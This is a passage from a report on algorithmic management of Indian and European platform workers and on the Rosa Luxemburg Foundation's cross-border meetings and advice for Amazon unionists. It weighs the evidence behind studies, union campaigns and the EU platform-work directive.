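The same problem affects the claim that Swiggy breaks up gatherings. One courier had seen a screen in a company office showing workers' locations, and believed that managers sent groups off in opposite directions to stop them from organising. But couriers waiting together outside a restaurant would scatter anyway when their orders came in, because the customers live in different places. Sanjay and colleagues call such suspicions "hunches" and say they are not far-fetched, because Swiggy has blocked protesting workers before. In their conclusions they are less cautious and describe the apparent randomness as deliberately designed. Their interviews do not establish this, though they do show that workers get no explanation that would let them rule it out.

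The sample is also uneven. Half of the 26 workers came from the Manesar warehouse, and only one was a ride-hailing driver. All 13 platform workers were men. A male organiser made the claim that women with children find auto-acceptance difficult and therefore earn less. This is probably true, but the study covers home services, where many of the beauticians are women, and the evidence should have come from them.

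The two Indian reports also describe Swiggy's gold, silver and bronze tiers differently. Madhulika T and colleagues cite a press report that workers are scored weekly and need 70 points for gold. Sanjay and colleagues write that gold requires 100 top ratings and certain checks, and that workers whose earnings fall below a guaranteed monthly amount receive 65 percent of the shortfall. With a guarantee of 20,000 rupees, someone who earned 16,000 would end up with 18,600, so the guarantee is not really a minimum. Swiggy may have changed its rules or run several schemes at once, but the differing accounts suggest that couriers would find the rules hard to plan around.

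### Comparison with other evidence

Fairwork (2024), a research project that scores platforms on their labour standards, interviewed 440 Indian platform workers. Urban Company, Swiggy and Zomato, which receive most of the criticism in the foundation's field study, shared the top score of six out of ten with the grocery platform bigbasket. Amazon Flex got two points, and the ride-hailing companies Ola and Uber got none.

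Urban Company was one of only two platforms that Fairwork credited with ensuring the local minimum wage after costs, but a company can do that and still penalise people for a technical fault, so this does not refute the workers' complaints. The scores do suggest that the foundation's researchers heard least from the sector where conditions may be worst. A much larger survey by the research group Paigam, which Sanjay and colleagues cite, helps to fill this gap. Of the 10,000 ride-hailing and food-delivery workers it covered in eight Indian cities, more than 68 percent complained of unexplained deductions.

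Rajora (2025) reports in *Algorithmic management of work led to decline in job quality* that a joint study by the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour, and the European Commission found that algorithmic management had made jobs worse in India and South Africa. In France and Italy, it had improved the organisation of work without significant harm to job quality. This supports Sanjay and colleagues' view that people and institutions matter as much as the software, and it means that their findings from Bengaluru may not apply to Berlin.

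European workers are still closely monitored. Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* covers online platform workers, not couriers or drivers. Among those aged 50 to 65, 68 percent said that platforms tracked their time, compared with 80 percent of younger workers. For tracking of communications, the figures were 52 and 72 percent. Men and women reported similar rates, as did people with different levels of education. Eurofound suggests that older workers may use their experience and reputation to choose less controlled work. If so, being able to find other work protects them better than a degree does, and the blocked drivers in Erfurt no longer had that option.

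### Couriers elsewhere and click work

In December 2022 the foundation also held an online meeting with the Kritisches China-Forum on organising food couriers in mainland China, Hong Kong and Germany. Sixty people from 19 countries took part, according to LabourNet (2023). The meeting was a response to a rise in courier protests worldwide, and especially to two solidarity campaigns, one for the Chinese courier Mengzhu and one for riders at the German grocery-delivery company Gorillas. Such a meeting can spread tactics, but the legal risks couriers face differ greatly between countries. Police in Beijing had detained Mengzhu in 2021 after he organised fellow couriers, while the Gorillas riders mainly risked their jobs.

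Other political foundations also work in this field. The trade-union centre of the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a foundation close to Germany's Social Democrats, supported a meeting of African unions and couriers' representatives in Nairobi in April 2026 (Mwanika 2026). They met to prepare for that year's International Labour Conference, where governments, employers and unions negotiate the ILO's standards. In 2025 the conference had decided to work towards a convention on platform work, which would bind only the countries that ratify it.

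The foundation has given online task work much less attention than warehouse and delivery work. In 2021, IT for Change studied Indian women working on Amazon's task platform, Mechanical Turk, with Sadhana Sanjay as one of the researchers.

### The demands and the law

Madhulika T and colleagues want governments to regulate algorithms in all workplaces, with guidelines for each sector, because they found that the software doesn't account for working conditions. For example, it rules out breaks at peak times even in extreme weather. They also want governments to guarantee every worker fair wages and freedom of association, because pay is unpredictable and workers who might organise are under surveillance.

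Sanjay and colleagues go further and want workers' representatives to help design the software from the start, because workers had no say in their targets. To counter the secrecy about ratings and job allocation, they propose a public register in which companies would have to disclose what their systems optimise. In response to GPS and camera tracking, they demand strict limits on data collection and a right for unions to see the data. They would ban some practices outright, including automatic deactivation without review by an independent person and software that pushes down individual wages. They also want public money for alternatives such as cooperatives, but their interviews give this demand less support. The Namma Yatri driver they interviewed still complained of getting fewer rides after cancellations, although the company charges drivers a flat fee instead of a commission.

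Indian law offers little of this so far. According to Sanjay and colleagues, Rajasthan's law on platform work does not cover algorithms. Karnataka's 2025 law gives individual workers a limited right to information, but it does not give unions an equivalent right or set up a body that could overturn automated decisions.

The EU directive on platform work meets several of the demands. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account, and the worker can demand an explanation and a review. Platforms may not process data on private conversations or use data to predict whether someone will join a union. They must also inform and consult workers' representatives about automated systems. Under these rules, the Urban Company worker with the missed notification could at least have insisted on a reasoned answer. But the reviewer may work for the platform, while Sanjay and colleagues want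 an independent one. They also want workers to have a role in the design, which goes further than consultation. The directive does not create a public register of algorithms or ban individually calculated pay.

The directive also applies only to labour platforms, so it gives no new rights to employees in logistics and warehousing, where Eurofound sees algorithmic management spreading in particular. Many workers could be left out. In a survey of all 27 member states, more than 90 percent of workers used digital devices (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and Wright, *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in Europe*, 2025), though using a device does not mean that software manages the work. It is less clear whether the directive covers drivers for Amazon's subcontractors. It protects people who work for a platform through an intermediary, but Amazon could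 argue that a retailer delivering its own parcels is not a labour platform.

EFF, an American digital-rights organisation, argues that workers need unions to enforce the directive because they can rarely take on their bosses alone. The experience of drivers in Erfurt supports this argument. They already had legal rights to a minimum wage, sick pay and limited hours, but many learned of these rights only at an advice centre. Even the data protection commissioner had trouble pursuing the matter, because none of the subcontractors had its registered office in Thuringia at the time of his opinion.

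## Meetings, training and advice for Amazon workers across borders

Amazon could move orders abroad during ver.di's strikes, so the strikers wanted to get to know the workers who would pack those orders. The foundation helped by hosting meetings, inviting guests and publishing advice.

### Berlin, October 2015

On 3 and 4 October 2015 the foundation brought German, Spanish and Polish Amazon unionists together in Berlin. According to the foundation's own report, by Jörn Boewe and the foundation's Florian Wilde, the meeting began with a public discussion at ver.di's headquarters. Bernd Riexinger, then a leader of Die Linke, spoke alongside unionists from Madrid and Poland and Christian Krähling, a shop steward who had helped start the strikes at Bad Hersfeld. The next morning, more than 50 ver.di officials and workers from every German Amazon warehouse met the visitors without an audience.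 Boewe and Schulten put total attendance at around 70.

The participants compared pay and working hours and found that managers in the three countries treated unions in much the same way. They also exchanged contacts and talked about joint action, but Boewe and Wilde mention no plan or date for it. The visitors could hardly have promised any, because their unions had little influence at Amazon. The Spanish union CCOO had just won two of the 13 seats on the Madrid works council, where a list close to management held ten. In Poland, Amazon had publicly recognised the union Solidarność but refused to talk to it and ignored its letters.

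Boewe and Wilde mention no French participants either, although Krähling told the audience that during strikes Amazon moved as many orders as it could from Bad Hersfeld to Orléans. His union group had made contact with French workers, who held their first small strikes in 2014, before the foundation's meeting. Unions from France, Britain and the Czech Republic took part in separate meetings run by UNI Global Union.

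The most concrete result was that CCOO joined the exchange between Amazon unions for the first time. In September 2016 its delegates protested outside Amazon's offices in Luxembourg with delegates from six other countries. The Berlin meeting may have helped bring them there, but UNI was expanding its own meetings at the time and might well have reached CCOO without the foundation's help.

Boewe and Schulten later called the meeting a small quantum leap because union officials, shop stewards and local solidarity groups had debated together. Both had taken part in the event they were judging, Schulten as chair of the public discussion and Boewe as the foundation's reporter on the weekend.

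### A network of officials and a network of workers

Amazon workers cooperate internationally through two main networks. UNI set up a working group on Amazon in July 2014, which grew into the UNI Amazon Alliance, with unions from 23 countries. Amazon Workers International (AWI) began in 2015, when members of Workers' Initiative, a Polish grassroots union outside UNI, travelled from Poznań to Bad Hersfeld to meet members of ver.di.

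*Blocking the global factory* (Goldmann, 2023), a doctoral thesis at the Scuola Normale Superiore in Florence, provides the most detailed independent comparison of the alliance and AWI. Senior union officials make up most of the alliance and set its agenda, and its conferences attract 100 to 150 people. AWI's meetings usually have 30 to 50 participants, most of them warehouse workers. One Polish activist said the only condition for joining was to be organising with others in one's own warehouse.

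The alliance has money, and its officials can approach investors and members of the European Parliament. UNI provides interpreters and training, and member unions share research. The big unions can also call legal strikes. With the alliance's help, unions in Germany, Italy, Poland and Spain have coordinated strikes since 2017 on occasions such as Black Friday. However, country reports take up about half of the conference time, and Boewe and Schulten observed that unions tended to stress their successes and play down their difficulties in these reports. This makes the reports of little use for learning why an organising drive failed.

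AWI's supporters argue that people on the shop floor know best when a stoppage will hurt the company. In Goldmann's text, an activist from Workers' Initiative gives an example from November 2020. Workers at a warehouse in southern Poland heard that temporary workers would get a bonus and permanent staff would not. Within hours, dozens of forklift drivers stopped work for a few minutes, and the night shift later stopped for an hour. A distant official could not have planned this, but the drivers did not need an international network to do it either.

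The "Safe Package" campaign is better evidence that AWI makes a difference. Polish unions had written leaflets on how to work slowly by following every safety rule, which is useful in Poland, where Amazon workers find it almost impossible to call a legal strike. AWI translated the leaflets into German and French, and workers handed them out on Black Friday 2020. A sponsor matters more to AWI than to UNI because AWI has no full-time organisers and its meetings sometimes need seven languages.

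The two networks could easily have become rivals, because ver.di is allied with Solidarność inside UNI, while some of ver.di's most active members at Amazon were working with Workers' Initiative, which competes with Solidarność for members. Ver.di did not take sides and offered to help the two Polish unions get along. By 2019, Boewe and Schulten described their relationship as basically cooperative. Sarrah Kassem, a political economist at the University of Tübingen, writes in Social Europe's *How platform workers show solidarity and organise* that both networks stress the need to mobilise across borders as well as nationally.

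Boewe and Schulten suggested that the foundation could connect activists from such different traditions. This was plausible because the foundation had dealings with both sides. In September 2015 it and the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung helped to fund a UNI meeting for Amazon workers in Leipzig, and it later hosted AWI. UNI and AWI are also linked through some AWI activists who belong to UNI member unions.

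### The dispute over a European works council

A European works council is a body through which a company informs and consults staff representatives from several countries. In 2017 the alliance dropped its aim of creating one at Amazon, preferring to expand beyond Europe and build strength in the warehouses. Spanish, Italian and French unions still asked Amazon for negotiations in March 2018, expecting a formal body to give them more influence. Ver.di opposed this. Boewe and Schulten argued that the talks let Amazon look friendly to workers while playing the national unions off against each other.

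The council came into being in July 2022 after four years of talks. According to Goldmann, it meets twice a year and can learn about matters such as relocations only within narrow limits. It cannot bargain over pay. One condition for a special meeting is that a plan affects about 12,000 employees in the EU, so Amazon could close a warehouse with 3,000 workers without having to hold one. Ver.di's doubts were therefore reasonable, but Goldmann expects the council to give unions some useful information and contacts.

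### Geneva, January 2023

From 20 to 23 January 2023, about 30 Amazon workers and supporters attended an AWI meeting at the foundation's Geneva office. In *Amazon Transatlantic Networking*, Wilde (2023) lists ver.di members and a solidarity group from Leipzig, Workers' Initiative, the French union Solidaires and the Spanish CGT. Activists also came from Italy, from a union still forming in Belgium, and from Amazonians United, a network of worker-run groups in the United States. Four people travelled from the United States and two from Canada, though the network had hardly ever managed to bring workers from outside Europe before.

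Unionists from Turkey and India cancelled at the last minute. Jan Leidecker, who ran the office, said that including the global South remained a "mammoth task".

The participants discussed working conditions, a wave of dismissals and Amazon's growing control of the last mile, the final stage of delivery. They agreed on an action for the tenth anniversary of the first German strike and further actions for Black Friday. They also met Nick Rudikoff, who coordinated UNI's Amazon campaign, so the foundation brought the two networks together on this occasion. At the end, they all said they wanted to keep working with the foundation, although they were its guests at the time.

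The foundation offered them two ways to continue. One was its strike conference on trade union renewal. The fifth was held in Bochum that May, and Amazon activists had already met at earlier ones. The other was Organizing for Power, an online training programme for trade unionists around the world, with a course starting on 2 February. The participants discussed a version for Amazon workers, but it is unclear whether it took place.

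The foundation later closed its Geneva office and moved that office's articles to the New York office's website, without naming anyone to take over the contacts with AWI. AWI could continue without the Geneva office, since it had met twice a year in places such as Poznań, Leipzig and Madrid, but it lost a host that had helped make a transatlantic meeting possible.

### Advice from the New York office

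The foundation's New York office also published advice on organising in the United States. The journalist Jaffe (2021) wrote *Organizing Big Tech* just after Amazon workers in Bessemer, Alabama, had voted against a union. She reports the organiser Jane McAlevey's criticism that the union hurried to the vote without testing its support, and made no house calls because of the pandemic.

Jaffe compares this defeat with other approaches to organising. At Google, about 900 people had joined a union that included subcontracted staff and did not seek an official election. They were a small fraction of the workforce, but the union got a suspended data-centre worker reinstated. In Minnesota, East African warehouse workers organised through a community group, the Awood Center, and got Amazon to negotiate about prayer time, although the company refused to call it bargaining.

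Jaffe's advice from these cases is fairly clear, though she doesn't set it out as a formal plan. Workers need a strong group inside the workplace and allies outside it, and should not expect much from the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that supervises union elections. The board once made Amazon post a notice at a Virginia warehouse listing 22 violations that the company promised not to repeat. Jaffe thought this had done little to help workers organise.

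Hans-Christian Stephan addressed the question a year later in *Amazon Workers Strike Back*, which the Rosa Luxemburg Foundation published in English after a union won an election at Amazon for the first time. Stephan says openly that he had been involved with AWI for years. His main interviewee was Ira, an organiser with Amazonians United. Stephan treats the election winners fairly, but his evidence on strikes comes mostly from people in his own network.

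### Winning an election or building strike power

The election took place at JFK8, a fulfilment centre on Staten Island in New York. The Amazon Labor Union (ALU), founded by current and former workers, won it in spring 2022 with 2,654 votes. A team of 15 organisers had spent a year talking to colleagues during breaks and at the bus stop, often in their own languages. About half of the organisers had taken jobs at Amazon to help.

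Amazonians United does not seek such elections, because it thinks the official procedure favours Amazon's lawyers and consultants. It also wants to stay free to strike, which American union contracts often rule out for years. Its groups usually start with a petition and walk out if managers ignore it. After a tornado killed six people at an Illinois delivery station in December 2021, workers at six New York stations demanded the right to carry phones, and Amazon dropped its ban. Workers in Chicago got a pay rise after walkouts that month, but those who walked out in New York in March 2022 did not.

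Ira argues for concentrating on delivery stations because they are small. Perhaps 10 to 12 stations serve New York City, with about 200 workers each, or 2,000 to 2,400 in all. JFK8 has 6,000 to 8,000 workers, and other fulfilment centres can supply the city if JFK8 stops. If strikes at half the stations were enough to disrupt deliveries, organisers would have to win support in workplaces with only 1,000 to 1,200 people in total.

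However, the ALU's 2,654 voters outnumber the entire workforce of those stations. Stephan doubts that these voters could stop JFK8, because even if they all went on strike, they would be only a third of 8,000 workers. With 6,000 workers, the share would be 44 percent. The same doubt applies to the stations, because if a third of the workers at each of five stations walked out, that would be about 330 people, and Amazon might be able to cover for them.

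Ira's answer is for workers to stop when their shift can no longer catch up, and at sites with overlapping delivery areas, so that neither site can take over the other's parcels. This could work, but it requires several small groups to act together in a workforce that changes quickly. Neither Ira nor Stephan says how many parcels such walkouts have delayed.

Stephan was right that Amazon would stall at JFK8. The ALU joined the Teamsters, a large transport union, in 2024. On 1 April 2026 the labour board ruled that Amazon had illegally refused to bargain, but the ruling allowed the company to challenge the election in court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Can Contest NYC Union in Court After NLRB Decision* (2026). Amazon maintains that the union does not represent anyone at the warehouse and that the company therefore has no duty to bargain, according to the order quoted in FreightWaves'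 *Staten Island showdown*. In NYCvsAmazon's *NYC vs Amazon* (2026), an invitation to a rally on 15 December 2026, the union's supporters write that Amazon is still refusing to negotiate.

The delay shows how little an election victory can achieve without further pressure. The winner, the Amazon Labor Union, seems to agree, since its fundraising appeal *Hold Amazon Accountable!* lists organising a majority of workers and preparing for strikes among the tasks ahead. But the delay doesn't prove that walkouts at delivery stations would have achieved more, since Amazonians United has no contract either and does not want one.

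Unions can also take legal action at delivery sites. In June 2026 a labour board judge ordered Amazon to bargain with the Teamsters at a delivery centre in San Francisco (Campbell, 2026, *NLRB Judge Hits Amazon With Bargaining Order At SF Facility*). Amazon is appealing against that order too, according to Bhutani in *NLRB Orders Amazon to Bargain With Teamsters at San Francisco Facility*.

In New York the union is also organising the drivers, most of whom work for subcontractors. In October the Teamsters (2026) announced that drivers at a site in Queens had joined. Labor Notes' *Amazon Package Drivers Rev Up Organizing to Become Direct Employees* (2026) reports that a bill before the city would make Amazon employ such drivers directly. If it passes, it will settle which company the drivers bargain with, which an election at JFK8 or a walkout inside a station cannot do.

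### Make Amazon Pay and the question of influence

Make Amazon Pay is a campaign of strikes and protests held every year around Black Friday. UNI, AWI and the left-wing network Progressive International organised it jointly, and it began in 2020 with actions in 15 countries. For 2025, Progressive International's *How we Make Amazon Pay* (2025) announced actions in 38 countries and strikes at nine German warehouses. The organisers published these figures on the day, so they are better evidence of what was planned than of what took place.

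In 2026 the campaign's Luxembourg branch focused its protest on working conditions, with support from the trade union OGBL (Le Bras, 2026, *Amazon : « L'État, c'est moi ! »*). That same week, 32 union leaders from 19 countries called on governments to stop buying from Amazon (Gruenberg, 2026, *On 'Black Friday,' global labor demands ending government ties with Amazon*). At UNI conferences years earlier, officials of the British union GMB had suggested using public contracts as leverage.

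None of these accounts credits the foundation. It had contact with the campaign through a representative who came to Geneva, where the workers agreed on Black Friday actions. But Make Amazon Pay had held three annual days of action by then and would almost certainly have held a fourth anyway. The campaign helped bring workers to the meeting. A works councillor from Bad Hersfeld, whom Goldmann quotes, said that AWI had met new colleagues through Black Friday and invited some of them to Geneva.

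The only action that clearly came out of a meeting was a rally in Geneva, which the AWI participants held outside the British consulate to support the first strike at Amazon in the UK, due a few days later. Both Goldmann and Wilde report the rally, but organizing it required little more than having 30 activists in the same city.

The organisers' accounts are not enough to show whether the contacts had larger effects, such as more strikes. To find out, researchers would have to compare warehouses that sent people with similar ones that did not. They cannot do this within Germany for the Berlin meeting, because workers came from every German warehouse. AWI's members were already organising before they came to Geneva, so more strikes at their warehouses afterwards would not show that the meeting had caused them.
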